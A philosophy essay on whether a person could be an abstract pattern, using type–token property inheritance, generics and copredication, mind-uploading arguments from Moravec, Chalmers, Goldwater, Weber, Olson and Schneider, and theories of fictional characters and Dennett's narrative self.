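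Linda Wetzel doubted that any neat rule connects a type's properties to those of its instances. In an encyclopedia entry that Liebesman's has since replaced, she discussed Sylvain Bromberger's proposal that a type has exactly those properties that all its instances share and that we can infer from some instances to the rest, such as the boiling point of an element. Words don't fit this proposal, because spoken instances of a word have no spelling, and British speakers pronounce "extraordinary" with anything from two to six syllables. Wetzel thought that a type's properties depend on those of some of its instances "in a complex way", and that instances also get some of their properties from the type. If dependence runs in both directions, a theorist can't assume that the type always gets its properties from its instances.

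### The grizzly bear's hump

"The grizzly bear has a hump" is a generic sentence, one that describes a kind and allows for exceptions. A grizzly born without a hump wouldn't make it false, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although drakes don't. Other sentences about kinds can't describe individuals. "The grizzly once numbered ten thousand in California", for example, gives the size of a population.

Most linguists therefore analyse the two sorts of sentence differently. *What copredication can(not) teach us* (Liebesman and Magidor, 2026) illustrates the standard view with potatoes. On this view, "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" is about the species, while "Potatoes are starchy" contains an unspoken device called Gen and means roughly that individual potatoes are generally starchy. If "the pattern thinks" works like the second sentence, it means that the pattern's instances generally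 think. Only the instances would then be thinkers, so the sentence would not support the claim that the pattern itself thinks.

Liebesman and Magidor reject the standard view, partly because it has trouble with "Potatoes, which were first cultivated in South America, are starchy", in which one subject takes both predicates. They also point out that "Two animals bark: dingos and dogs" is true, though far more than two individual animals bark. They conclude that kinds themselves can be starchy or bark, though in a different way from individuals.

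Critics object that this gives the wrong meaning to "Cats lick themselves". If the subject is the species, the sentence means that the species licks the species, which would be true even if every cat licked only its neighbour. Liebesman and Magidor reply that "Jane and John love themselves" naturally means that Jane loves Jane and John loves John, although nobody thinks it contains Gen. Something else must produce that reading, they argue, and it could do the same in the sentence about cats. They also think that such sentences can be true when the members of a group act on one another. For example, a nursery worker can truly say that four-year-olds clean up after themselves even if each child wipes up someone else's spilt milk.

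Even if this is right, generic sentences don't give the pattern theorist enough. "The dog feels pain" is true even when every dog is comfortable, because it describes what dogs are like, not how any dog feels now. A person's toothache, by contrast, happens at a particular time, such as from four o'clock to six. The theorist therefore needs cases in which something happening to an instance is also happening to the type.

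### One book on a shelf of three

Such cases occur in what linguists call copredication, where a sentence joins predicates suited to different sorts of thing. In "The bestselling book is on the shelf", the bestseller seems to be a work with many copies, while the thing on the shelf seems to be one copy. Noam Chomsky took examples like this to show that words such as "book" don't strictly refer to things in the world. Liebesman and Magidor think they show only that one property can belong to very different things in very different ways. A painting can be interesting because of its colours and a lecture because of its argument, but both are interesting in the same sense.

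They imagine a shelf that holds three copies of *War and Peace* and nothing else. "Three books are on the shelf" is true if the speaker is counting copies. But someone could also truly say, "Exactly one book is on the shelf; Tolstoy wrote it, and it has been in print for over a century." Since there are three copies, the one book must be the work, so the work is on the shelf. It is there because a copy of it is, which their earlier paper describes as inheriting a property from an instance.

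A work doesn't inherit every property of its copies. Some copies of a book have maroon covers and others orange ones, so a work that inherited everything from its copies would be both maroon and not maroon. And if all three copies on the shelf are wrinkled, it still isn't true that exactly one book on the shelf is wrinkled. Liebesman and Magidor infer that the work is on the shelf but is not wrinkled. They don't expect any formula to predict which properties a work inherits, and they compare this to the way wholes get properties from their parts. For example, a table touches the wall if one of its legs does, but a person is alive although her atoms are not.

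A rival theory treats a book as a compound of a physical copy and a text, so that one thing is literally both red and by Tolstoy. *Property Inheritance, Deferred Reference and Copredication* (Gotham 2021) defends and develops this theory against critics who had argued that it miscounts. In a shop with ten wrinkled copies of *War and Peace* and two of *Wuthering Heights*, they said, it implies that exactly one wrinkled book is by Tolstoy, when the right answer is ten. A pattern theorist could borrow the idea and say that a person is a compound of an organism and a pattern. But the compound would have the organism as a part, so it would not be a type. Another instance of the same pattern would make another compound.

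The subject of a mixed sentence need not be abstract, either. If I say that the novel on my desk weighs a kilo and is witty, I may be talking about the copy, which itself weighs a kilo and is witty because it is a copy of a witty work. Liebesman and Magidor analyse "The wrinkled book is by Tolstoy" in this way. By the same reasoning, when a woman says she weighs nine stone and has a dry sense of humour, she may be talking about an organism in both cases.

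### Pain and Paris

Under Wollheim's rule, being in this room doesn't pass from a copy to the work, since a copy needn't be in this room to be a copy. But if the work is on the shelf in the three-copy case, and the shelf is in this room, then the work is in this room, even though this seems like a property no type could inherit. Dates seem to pass from instances to works too. Liebesman and Magidor say that the *Moonlight Sonata* itself started at half past one every day this week if someone practised it then. A manager at a printing works who said "*War and Peace* was printed on Tuesday, and it's the longest novel on our list" would be talking about the work.

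In these cases, a predicate is true of the work if it is true of at least one copy. The work can be in many rooms at once and be printed on many days, so copies in different places don't conflict. The corresponding negative predicates don't carry over from a single copy. If one copy is in the next room, that copy is not on the shelf, but *War and Peace* may still be on the shelf because another copy is there.

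Suppose a pattern has two instances, as Think 1.3 had two runs. One is in pain in a dentist's chair in Leeds, and the other feels well on a beach near Lima. If "is in pain" passes from an instance to its pattern, as "is on the shelf" does, the pattern is in pain because the instance in Leeds is. This avoids the contradiction that Olson found in the program view, that the pattern is both in pain and not in pain, because "not in pain" doesn't pass. But the woman on the beach says, "I'm not in pain." If "I" stands for the pattern, she is wrong, and she couldn't discover her mistake by attending to how she feels. A theorist can say that she means "not in pain here", but that goes back to treating feelings as relations between a type and its instances.

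If "is in pain" is like "is wrinkled", the pattern is never in pain and the reply fails. It's hard to test which predicate "is in pain" resembles. Liebesman and Magidor start from sentences that everyone agrees are true and ask what their subjects must be. We have many such sentences about novels with several copies, but none about people with several instances. Their work shows that a type can share a surprising range of properties with its instances, but it gives no reason to think that pain is one of them.

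"Remembers Paris" is more favourable to the pattern theorist. Suppose one of two instances spends a week in Paris and later forgets it. The other has never been there, but it began as a copy of the first and has vivid impressions of the Seine. Neither instance remembers being in Paris, because one has forgotten and the other never went. A theorist can say that the pattern went there through the first and keeps the memory through the second, so the pattern remembers. *War and Peace* has likewise been in print for over a century, though no single copy has. "Remembers Paris" would then be a mental predicate true of the type but not of any instance.

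When one cat licks another, the species in a sense licks itself, but no cat has washed itself. Likewise, when one instance of a pattern visits Paris and another has the impressions, the pattern in a sense remembers its own visit. That sense may be good enough for a biographer, but a woman who says she remembers Paris ordinarily means that she was there herself and can recall it.

Traits and abilities are easier to attribute to types than episodes such as toothache. A copy of a novel is typically witty because the work is, and one might say that a woman is generous, or good at Latin, because she has a certain pattern. But the same person can be generous and have toothache, and the theorist needs a single subject for both.

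### Goldwater's runner

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that a mind could survive uploading only if it were abstract. He doesn't claim that minds are abstract, but he replies to people who think the idea is hopeless, and says his replies aren't decisive. Olson, one of his opponents, holds that abstract objects can't be persons because they never change or do anything.

Goldwater answers the point about change by saying that abstract informational objects do change, since an author can revise a novel and not merely a copy of it. One could object that the author has only replaced one sequence of words with another. But Liebesman and Magidor give reasons for thinking that a novel isn't just a sequence of words. Two versions that differ by a word or two may be the same novel, and if isolated aliens happened to write the text of *War and Peace* word for word, we might say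 they had written a different novel. A novel in this sense has an origin and a history, so it is less like the number seven than a program is when considered as a bare list of instructions. It would therefore be harder to use the weak claim to exclude a person who resembled a novel.

But not every change to a copy revises the work. The notes Liebesman wrote as an undergraduate in the margins of his copy of Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* didn't change Kripke's book. A revision changes the work because the author, or someone with the right authority, means it to. Nobody has that role when a nerve in a tooth becomes inflamed, so a toothache looks much more like a note in the margin than a revision. The theorist has to explain why what happens in one brain changes the pattern and not just one copy of it.

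Goldwater responds to the point that abstract objects don't do anything by saying that the physical things that embody them do. A follower of Descartes, who believes she is an immaterial soul with no legs, may still truly say "I can run fast" because her body can. Her remark is indirect, or elliptical. He suggests that someone who thinks persons are abstract can treat "I love you" or "I am thinking" in the same way.

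The comparison with a Cartesian soul does more to explain how an abstract person could run than how it could think. A Cartesian soul runs only in the sense that its body does, but it thinks in its own right, which is why Descartes identified himself with the soul rather than the body. An abstract person would also think only in the sense that its body does. If "I think" is just short for "the body that embodies me thinks", then strictly speaking I don't think. Liebesman and Magidor's account is more useful to the pattern theorist than Goldwater's, because on their account the work really is on the shelf, and "the work is on the shelf" isn't short for some other sentence.

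Goldwater also answers Derek Parfit, who suggested that one can't love a type as one loves a person, and that a type couldn't love one back. He replies that people do love symphonies, as opposed to particular performances of them. And if one person is a type then everyone is, so the lover and the loved are equally capable of love. That removes the unfairness Parfit seemed to see in loving a type, but it leaves open the possibility that neither can love.

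### One thinker or two

The theorist faces a dilemma. If the pattern thinks only because an instance does, then the instance is the primary thinker and seems the better candidate for being me. If the pattern and the instance both think in the full sense, then there are two thinkers whenever I think.

The most direct answer to the first half is to deny that the instance thinks. Liebesman and Magidor observe that "Jake has a toothache" may be true largely because of what is happening in his mouth, even though "Jake" doesn't refer to his mouth. The mouth itself doesn't have a toothache, so a thing can be in pain because of events in something else that isn't in pain. The theorist could say that a pattern is in pain because of events in an organism that feels nothing. This differs from the case of the book on the shelf, where the copy is on the shelf too.

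The position is consistent, but it gives up the analogy with novels and symphonies that made the reply attractive. It also requires that the organism feel nothing. Jake's mouth probably doesn't feel the pain that Jake feels, because a mouth doesn't complain, telephone the dentist or take an aspirin, but the organism does all of these things.

The theorist could instead accept that the pattern thinks only because its instance does, and insist that derivative thinking is still thinking. If so, the premise that no pattern thinks is false, and the critic has to rely instead on the premise that I think in my own right and the pattern doesn't. The theorist may ask how anyone knows this about themselves, since nothing in the feel of a toothache shows whether it is derivative. They may add that "I" could refer to a type even when an instance says it. Similarly, in the preface sentence "This book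 took me ten years to write", "this book" refers to the work, even though the sentence is printed in a particular copy. In a library stamp that reads "This book belongs to the city of Leeds", the same words refer to the copy.

The example shows that words in an instance can refer to its type. In the preface they do so because the author, who is neither the work nor the copy, meant the work. "I" usually refers to whoever is speaking or thinking, and on this half of the dilemma that is primarily the instance. An instance could decide to use "I" for its type, much as a football supporter who didn't play says "we won", but that choice of words would not make the type the one who has toothache.

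The best reply to the other half of the dilemma draws on how people count. If a painter uses three shades of red, we might say that the canvas has three colours, or one, but hardly anyone would say four, even though red is a colour and so is each shade. Liebesman and Magidor give the same explanation for why nobody says that a shelf with three copies of one work holds four books, counting the work as well as the copies. If adding a work to its copies is double counting, adding a pattern to the organism that instantiates it may be too, and it would then still be right to say that one person is thinking.

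This makes the dilemma's second half less absurd, but a rule about counting doesn't turn two things into one. Liebesman and Magidor hold that the work and the copy are distinct, and they note that people can count a general colour together with its shades in a special context, as when an art teacher lists red, crimson, scarlet and maroon as subjects for paintings. Asking whether I am a pattern creates such a context, because it means asking which of two things I am. If both think whatever I think, I can't tell which of them I am, just as the man with toothache couldn't tell whether he was a bundle or an organism.

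## An uploaded person

Whether a person is an organism or a pattern matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to escape death by uploading, which means scanning the information in a brain and using it to run a mind on a computer. The organism stays on the operating table, alive or dead, so the person can move to the computer only if she is something other than that organism. Advocates of uploading often say that she is a pattern, a view the philosopher Susan Schneider calls patternism.

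### Patterns that perpetuate themselves

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who coined the word "cybernetics" for the general study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave an early statement of the idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In a passage that Brain Pickings (2018) reprints, he writes that we describe an organism by answering questions that reveal its pattern, not by listing its molecules one by one. "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves," he concludes, and adds that a pattern is a message.

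These remarks don't fit together well. A message such as "Happy birthday" does nothing to keep itself going, though people repeat it and print it on cards. A living body keeps itself going by eating and repairing itself, but nobody can transmit a body the way they can transmit a message.

The roboticist Hans Moravec named this view "pattern identity" in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He rejects "body identity", the idea that a person lasts only as long as the material of her body does. He says he is who he is because of "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". In his view, if the process continues, he does too, and the rest is "mere jelly". He made the same case in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

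Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and champion of uploading, supports the view by pointing out that living things constantly exchange matter with their surroundings while their organisation stays much the same. He compares this to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. In a passage that Olson quotes in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Kurzweil suggests that he is perhaps "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time".

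Kurzweil's fact shows that a woman of forty isn't a particular collection of atoms, since she has few of the atoms she had at ten. It doesn't show that she is the arrangement of her atoms, because the organism has lasted those thirty years too, by taking in food and building itself out of it. The arrangement has also changed a good deal. Any arrangement that the girl and the woman share must be fairly loose, and other people may share it as well.

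All three writers conflate two claims. One is that a person *is* a pattern, in the sense of a type. The other is that she is a concrete thing that *lasts* as long as it keeps a pattern. A queue outside a bakery illustrates the difference. Customers join at the back and leave at the front, and the queue lasts as long as people keep standing in line. But the queue is not the arrangement of standing one behind another, which queues all over town share. The queue can grow, move forward and block a doorway, which the arrangement can't do.

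The objection that nothing abstract can think applies only to the claim that a person is the arrangement itself. If she is a concrete thing that lasts by keeping its arrangement, she can change and have effects, and saying that she thinks is no more a category mistake than saying that the queue blocks the door. The weak claim is no objection to a patternist who means only this, but the patternist still has to show that such a thing could get into a computer.

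### "I am not jelly"

Moravec thinks that the sentence "I am not jelly", printed in every copy of a book, is one message, which lasts until the last copy has gone and nobody can reconstruct it from memory. He thinks the same is true of people. Suppose a machine scans a man, takes him apart and sends the data to two receivers, each of which builds a copy out of fresh atoms. According to Moravec, both copies are the man, and if someone kills one immediately, the man is still alive.

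But if the copies live separate lives for a year, he says that killing one would be murder, because each has become a different person. Most people would agree that it would be murder, but this view is hard to reconcile with comparing a person to a message. If the person is the exact message, every new experience makes him somebody else, even if he is never copied. Moravec comes close to accepting this when he says that a backup tape holds a slightly different person from the one now living. If the person is something looser that survives decades of ordinary change, the copies should still share it, because after a year they differ far less from each other than a man of forty differs from the boy he was.

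The natural explanation is that the man grew out of the boy in one continuous process, while the copies have been separate processes since they left the receivers. That would justify Moravec's verdict about murder. But if we count people by counting processes, which are concrete, a person is no longer like a message.

### What a fax machine sends

Goldwater argues that uploading depends on the comparison to messages. A fax machine sends instructions down a telephone line, and another machine uses them to print a second sheet. As a child, Goldwater wondered how his father's fax machine could send the paper itself, and why the sheet was still there afterwards. He now thinks it was something of a category mistake to suppose that the paper could travel. If a scanner reads a woman's brain and sends the information to a computer, her brain doesn't travel either. So she can go to the computer only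 if she *is* the information, which is abstract.

Goldwater also compares a novelist and a painter who want their work to survive. The novelist will be content if any copy of her book survives, so scanning the text is enough. The painter wants the canvas itself to survive, and a scan saves only an image of it. Goldwater says the difference is that novels are abstract and paintings are not. Anything that can survive through copies, as a novel can, can also have many instances at once, all equally genuine. Yet most people think a perfect duplicate of a person would be an impostor, which suggests that they think of people as like paintings.

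Goldwater rejects the reply that a faxed letter is a material thing, made first of one sheet and then of another. The letter would then be in two places at once, because the original sheet is still in the first machine. It would also be almost weightless for a moment and travel at close to the speed of light.

The comparison with a fax machine also casts doubt on a common argument for uploading, which is that a person goes wherever her memories go. Many people draw this conclusion from two stories. In John Locke's, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's memories with it. In the transplant story, a cerebrum brings its owner's memories into a new skull. In both, the thing that holds the memories moves too, as the paper does when someone posts a letter instead of faxing it, so neither story shows that a person could go where only the contents of her memories go.

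The weakest step in Goldwater's argument is the assumption that only abstract things can move when somebody sends information. Suppose two friends start a game of chess in a café and finish it by telephone that evening, using boards at home. Theirs is a particular game, not a type, since other people who played the same moves would be playing a different game. It continued on new boards because the friends remembered where the pieces stood. If a person were a process like a game, perhaps she could continue on new hardware in the same way. Goldwater could reply that the friends make it one game, and they were not themselves transmitted. A game also does not play chess, so a patternist who takes this line must explain how a process can think.

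### One per cent a month

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that people might survive uploading, without treating them as abstract. He holds that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states, whether they consist of neurons or silicon. But he denies that organisation determines who someone is. If he had a molecule-for-molecule twin, killing him would still end his existence, even if the twin lived.

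His argument concerns a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. Let Dave₀ be the man before the first operation and Daveₙ the man after *n* months.

1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If *a* is the same person as *b*, and *b* is the same person as *c*, then *a* is the same person as *c*.
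3. So Dave₁₀₀, whose brain is entirely silicon, is the same person as Dave₀.

A critic could reject step 1, but the surgeons could replace Dave's neurons one at a time, and it is hard to believe that a single replacement could kill him. The critic could say instead that Dave dies gradually. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so by that reasoning perhaps everyone is gradually dying.

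Chalmers then speeds up the operation. If Dave survives it over a hundred months, he should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. In the extreme case, the surgeons replace his whole brain at once, and Chalmers finds it hard to see why that would differ in principle. He isn't certain, because there is also an argument that Dave wouldn't survive. If a scan left Dave's brain intact, it would be natural to say Dave was still the man in the chair and the system in the computer was a copy. It would be odd if destroying the brain turned the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

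Goldwater replies that gradual uploading isn't uploading. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't fax it to anyone. Sending information requires a source, a separate receiver and a channel between them, and it happens at some rate in bits per second. A thing that lasts while its parts are replaced isn't sent anywhere, so it has no such rate. Even if Dave survives the hundred operations, then, that doesn't suggest he could survive a scan. Nor has he outlived his body, just as people don't outlive theirs by replacing the cells they were born with. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) also lists uploading and neuron replacement as different procedures.

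Chalmers can resist part of this. In one version of the procedure he describes, tiny devices learn what each neuron does, take its place and pass its work by radio to a computer. In Moravec's similar story, a robot surgeon replaces a brain about a hundred neurons at a time. The patient is awake and presses a button to check that each simulation feels the same as the neurons it will replace. In the end all the thinking happens in a machine beside the table, and the surgeon disconnects the old body. Goldwater can say that the machine has become part of the patient, so nothing has gone to a separate receiver. But the patient wanted to leave his old body, and if he has, he may not care whether this counts as sending.

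Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, regards the dispute over the word as merely verbal. But he supports Goldwater's more important criticism of the step from slow replacement to a scan. Ordinary things survive gradual replacement of their parts but not sudden replacement. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car. If mechanics threw away every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the result would be a different car.

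Weber explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. He imagines a thing with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to bed in and become an old part. If someone replaces *r* parts in each unit of time, then 3*r* parts are still new at any moment once the work is under way. The share of the next state that comes from old parts is therefore

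1 − 3*r*/100.

Replacing one of the 100 parts per unit of time gives a share of 97%, replacing five gives 85%, and replacing ten gives 70%. Replacing all 100 at once gives a share of zero, because the next state then comes entirely from new parts.

These numbers are only illustrative, and Weber doesn't say how large the share must be. He accepts that there is either a sharp cut-off or a range of cases in which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. Either is harder to accept for oneself than for a car, but that doesn't show that speed is irrelevant. So Chalmers can plausibly hold that Dave survives the hundred months, without treating him as something abstract, but he hasn't shown that Dave survives a scan. Someone who thinks that people are animals will be stricter, and will say that Dave may be able to live with a silicon brain, as he could with an artificial heart, but can't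 survive without the rest of the animal.

### Two Wittgenstein societies

Transhumanists aim to improve and lengthen human life with future technology. They assume that technology could literally move a person from an organism to a computer, an assumption Olson calls the "central dogma". To test it, he supposes that a scan of Wittgenstein's brain survives from shortly before his death in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to make a replica of him to question about his work, while the Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself. If the central dogma is true, both projects should be possible. But each society would load the same scan into a computer in the same way, so there would be no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making a copy of him.

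Olson calls this the duplication problem, and he pairs it with a branching problem. If two computers receive the same scan, nothing could make one of the resulting people the original rather than the other. They can't both be the original, because one thing can't be two things. Some philosophers answer that a person survives only if there is no second copy. On that view, a second upload would end someone's life without affecting the first upload. A scan that left the brain unharmed would also be fatal, since the person in the chair and the person in the computer would both continue the original's mental life. Olson points out that Martians might be scanning him as he writes, in which case he would cease to exist without anyone noticing.

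Olson thinks both problems are symptoms of a deeper one. They arise equally for the teleporter in *Star Trek*, which sends no one into a computer, and they are much harder to construct for gradual uploading. The deeper problem, in his view, is that we are material things, and a material thing can't survive a change unless some of its matter carries over. No one can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. Olson doubted that anyone believed in gradual but not instant uploading, a position Weber now defends.

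Philosophers disagree about whether people need this kind of material continuity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that she dies.

Both of Olson's problems disappear if people are types. The two societies would each have the original Wittgenstein, and two uploads would be the same person, as two volumes can both be *Moby-Dick*. Olson rejects this solution because, as he argued about programs, types don't change. He also objects that a human organism has many patterns, including the position of its limbs and the flow of food through its gut. The patternist says that only one of these patterns thinks, and Olson asks what could make that one conscious. The patternist can't answer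 that to be conscious is to have a certain pattern, because the organism has that pattern and so would be conscious, and nobody can upload an organism.

Goldwater thinks that the difficulty of saying which pattern a person is arises for everything. It is equally hard to say whether a novel is the text with a certain comma or without it, or whether a man is a certain collection of atoms or that collection minus one. This helps with patterns that are nearly alike, but it doesn't answer Olson's point about the organism. If a pattern of brain activity is the right one because of, for example, its part in memory and decision, that seems an equally good reason to say that the organism with the brain thinks.

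### Data and the ship's computer

Susan Schneider comes to a similar conclusion about a person who is already a machine. In *Could an AI Be Immortal?*, an article in Nautilus, she imagines that Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, uploads his artificial brain to his ship's computer because hostile aliens are about to dismantle him. She argues that he doesn't survive. The ship's computer runs a new instance of his type of program, but Data is one particular machine, just as the Tesla in someone's driveway is one particular car and not the model. She denies that he is the program for reasons close to Olson's. She says that a program does nothing and is not in time, whereas we act and can tell by introspection that moments pass for us.

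The example is useful because Data has no living body, so nobody can attribute the verdict to a bias towards living bodies. Schneider also allows that he might last for billions of years if someone replaced his parts as they wore out. Hers is a good argument against the claim that Data is a program, but it doesn't show that he is the android. He might be a process that began in the android and continues in the ship's computer, like the game of chess.

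Another of Schneider's cases makes that harder to believe. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, reports that Schneider's book *Artificial You* discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a scan produces a duplicate of a person while the original mind remains in its old body, with all its limits. The process in the brain hasn't moved, and another has started elsewhere. If the process doesn't move when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain would make it move. Coseru adds that Schneider also has doubts about replacing neurons, which preserves continuity in space and time but raises other difficulties because the material changes.

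On page 297 of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit doubts that one could love a type or be loved by one. This doubt is more pressing for uploaded people than Goldwater's comparison with symphonies suggests. Suppose two copies of a man live in different cities for a year, and a woman who has spent that year with one of them is with him when he dies. If the man she loves is a type, he is alive and well in the other city. Someone who misses a concert may be content with another performance of the same symphony, but the woman is unlikely to be content with the other copy. Goldwater suggests that not every abstract object has to be a type, and that a person might be a special kind of informational object. But if that object has instances in both cities, she has the same reason to grieve.

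A patternist could say that her grief is real but mistaken. Moravec takes this view of the fear of death in someone who has a recent backup. He accepts that the fear may well persist, but he attributes it to our "one-copy past" and thinks it is no more justified than a fear of flying. He is right only if the backup would be the same person, which is the point in dispute.

### What a defender of uploading must choose

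Moravec promises backups on tape, spare copies and journeys by laser to a neutron star. To keep these promises, a defender of uploading has to say that people are abstract, and then explain how an abstract thing can think, even if only through its instances. If she says that people are concrete, she has no special difficulty explaining how they think, but she can then offer only the slow replacement of their parts. This could give a person a silicon brain, but it would not make the person any easier to send by laser.

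Olson thinks the theory of temporal parts offers the best hope of avoiding this choice. If any temporal parts of any things make up a further thing, then something consists of a woman until midnight and a computer after that. This thing is concrete, it thinks throughout if the woman and the computer do, and no matter has to pass from her to the computer. If two computers receive her scan, there were two people all along, who shared their earlier years as two railway lines share a stretch of track. But there is also a thing that consists of the woman until midnight and her neighbour after that. The theorist has to explain why the thing that ends as a computer is a person and this one isn't. An attractive answer is that a person's later stages must be ones that her earlier stages have a selfish reason to care about.

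Olson tests this answer by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain without harming it and use the scan to create a person in a computer. They will then torture either that person or the man whose brain they scanned, and they let Olson choose. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much rather they tortured the person in the computer. This suggests that the computer person's future isn't his own in the way that matters. It also counts against the view that the original person dies but uploading preserves everything worth caring about.

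A defender might object that this scan leaves Olson alive, and that he would feel differently about an upload if it were all that was left of him. Olson replies that no philosopher he knows of has held such a view, since whether someone's future matters to him shouldn't depend on who else exists. But he admits that his reactions may be mistaken. Chalmers is more hopeful about instant uploading but would still choose gradual uploading if he could.

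## Fictional characters and the narrative self

Anyone who says that people are abstract has to explain how an abstract thing can think. Fictional characters may seem to prove that one can. Readers say that Sherlock Holmes is clever, suspects the stepfather and remembers Irene Adler. Many philosophers also hold that Holmes is an abstract object that Arthur Conan Doyle created by writing stories. If both are right, at least one abstract object thinks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that each person's self is also a sort of fictional character.

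### What is true of Sherlock Holmes

Peter van Inwagen, who believes that fictional characters exist, dealt with such remarks in a 1977 article, "Creatures of Fiction", by distinguishing the properties a character has from those an author ascribes to it in a story. As Sanson (2016) explains in *Frivolous Fictions*, Holmes has the property of being a fictional character, though nobody ascribes it to him in the stories. Conan Doyle ascribes to him the property of being a detective, but Holmes doesn't have it.

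A sentence about Holmes can be true of the character, true in the stories, or both. "Conan Doyle created Holmes" is true of the character, but in the stories Holmes was born like anyone else. "Holmes is clever" is true in the stories, but the character Conan Doyle created has never worked anything out. "Holmes is famous" is true both ways. The character is famous because millions of people have read about him, while the detective in the stories is famous because Watson publishes accounts of his cases. If nobody had bought Conan Doyle's stories, the character would have been obscure, but Holmes would still have been famous in the stories.

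| Sentence | As a property Holmes has | As a property Conan Doyle ascribes to him |
|---|---|---|
| "Conan Doyle created Holmes" | true | false |
| "Holmes is clever" | false | true |
| "Holmes is famous" | true | true |

Mental predicates, like "clever", aren't literally true of fictional characters on van Inwagen's view. *Fictional characters*, a New York University handout on van Inwagen, uses the example of Mrs Gamp, the nurse in Dickens's *Martin Chuzzlewit*. He holds that she exists but was not old, fat or fond of gin in 1843. This is his reply to the argument that she doesn't exist, because if she did she would have been all of these things, and there was no such woman. In his view, she isn't a woman and has hardly any of the properties a woman could have. Her properties include being a satiric villainess and a creation of Dickens.

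Ascribing a property to something doesn't give it that property, even in a weaker sense. If a newspaper editor ascribes a theft to a bishop who has stolen nothing, the bishop isn't a thief to any degree. Unlike the editor, a novelist isn't trying to inform anyone. *Fictional Entities*, an essay on the metaphysics of characters, distinguishes sentences inside a story from what readers later say about its content. Its example of the first kind is the remark that Holmes was "the most perfect reasoning and observing machine that the world has seen". Conan Doyle wasn't making a claim when he wrote that, so he made no false claim about an abstract object.

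Edward Zalta drew a similar distinction in 1983. In his terms, Holmes *encodes* being a detective but doesn't *exemplify* it. Conan Doyle could have made Holmes encode a toothache by adding one sentence to a story, without adding any pain to the world. This counts against a pattern theorist's hope that encoding is a second, equally good way of thinking and feeling.

Other philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* calls antirealists, deny that there is any such object as Holmes. They take "Holmes does not exist" to mean that a complete list of what there is would not include him. In Kendall Walton's 1990 version of the view, readers who call Holmes clever are playing a game of make-believe, like children who point at a tree stump and shout that the bear has woken up. The view has more trouble explaining "Conan Doyle created Holmes", because critics who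 say this aren't pretending. Van Inwagen believes that Holmes exists but doesn't think, and antirealists believe that there is no Holmes, so neither view gives the pattern theorist an example of an abstract object that thinks.

### A point that weighs nothing

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, begins with an object's centre of gravity. This is the average position of the object's matter, with heavier parts counting for more. For an object with two parts, of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ along a line, it lies at

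(*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Suppose a jug weighs 990 grams and has its centre of gravity on its central axis, at position 0. Someone sticks a 10-gram piece of chewing gum on the handle, 10 centimetres from the axis. The centre of gravity is now at (990 × 0 + 10 × 10)/1000 = 0.1 centimetres, so it has shifted a millimetre towards the handle, though no part of the jug has moved with it. Dennett points out that the centre of gravity need not pass through the positions in between.

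A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour. Dennett calls it an abstraction and a "theorist's fiction", but he doesn't mean this as a criticism, since physicists could hardly do without it. He imagines a steam-powered unicycle whose centre of gravity always happens to coincide with a certain iron atom in the crankshaft. He says it would still be a category mistake to conclude that the centre of gravity *is* the atom. Someone who wonders whether centres of gravity are really neutrinos has made the same mistake.

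A centre of gravity is an unusual abstract object because, unlike the number seven, it has a location and can move. It is less clear whether it causes anything. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, "because its centre of gravity is so low" is a good answer, and it competes with "because it's nailed to the table", which plainly gives a cause. But gravity pulls on every part of the lamp, and the centre of gravity sums up the effect of those pulls. There is no additional pull on the point itself. If the weak claim rests on the fact that abstract objects cause nothing, it still applies to centres of gravity.

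### The hero of the brain's story

Dennett holds that a self, like a centre of gravity, is an abstraction, and that people use it to make sense of one another. Just as an observer can predict what a chair will do by working out its centre of gravity, he can predict what a woman will do by treating her words and movements as coming from a single source with beliefs and plans. People interpret themselves in the same way. In Dennett's view, a person's brain produces a running autobiography, and the self is its main character. Looking for that self among the brain's cells would be like looking for a centre of gravity among a chair's atoms.

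Dennett thinks selves resemble fictional characters in being partly indeterminate. Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, although Conan Doyle never counts them, because readers may assume that his nose is normal. But there is no fact about whether he has a mole on his left shoulder blade. An author can settle such questions later. John Updike wrote several novels about a man called Rabbit Angstrom. If readers had asked for another about Rabbit's youth, Updike would have had to invent the details. Dennett says that people do this constantly with their own lives, and that they change the characters they are by rethinking their memories.

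This is plausible for some mental predicates. There may have been no fact about whether a young man wanted to be a doctor until he began telling people that he did. It is much less plausible for a toothache. If a woman's tooth hurt at noon last Tuesday, that remains true even if she has forgotten it and her life story never mentions it. A dog with a rotten tooth also feels pain, even though it has no autobiography.

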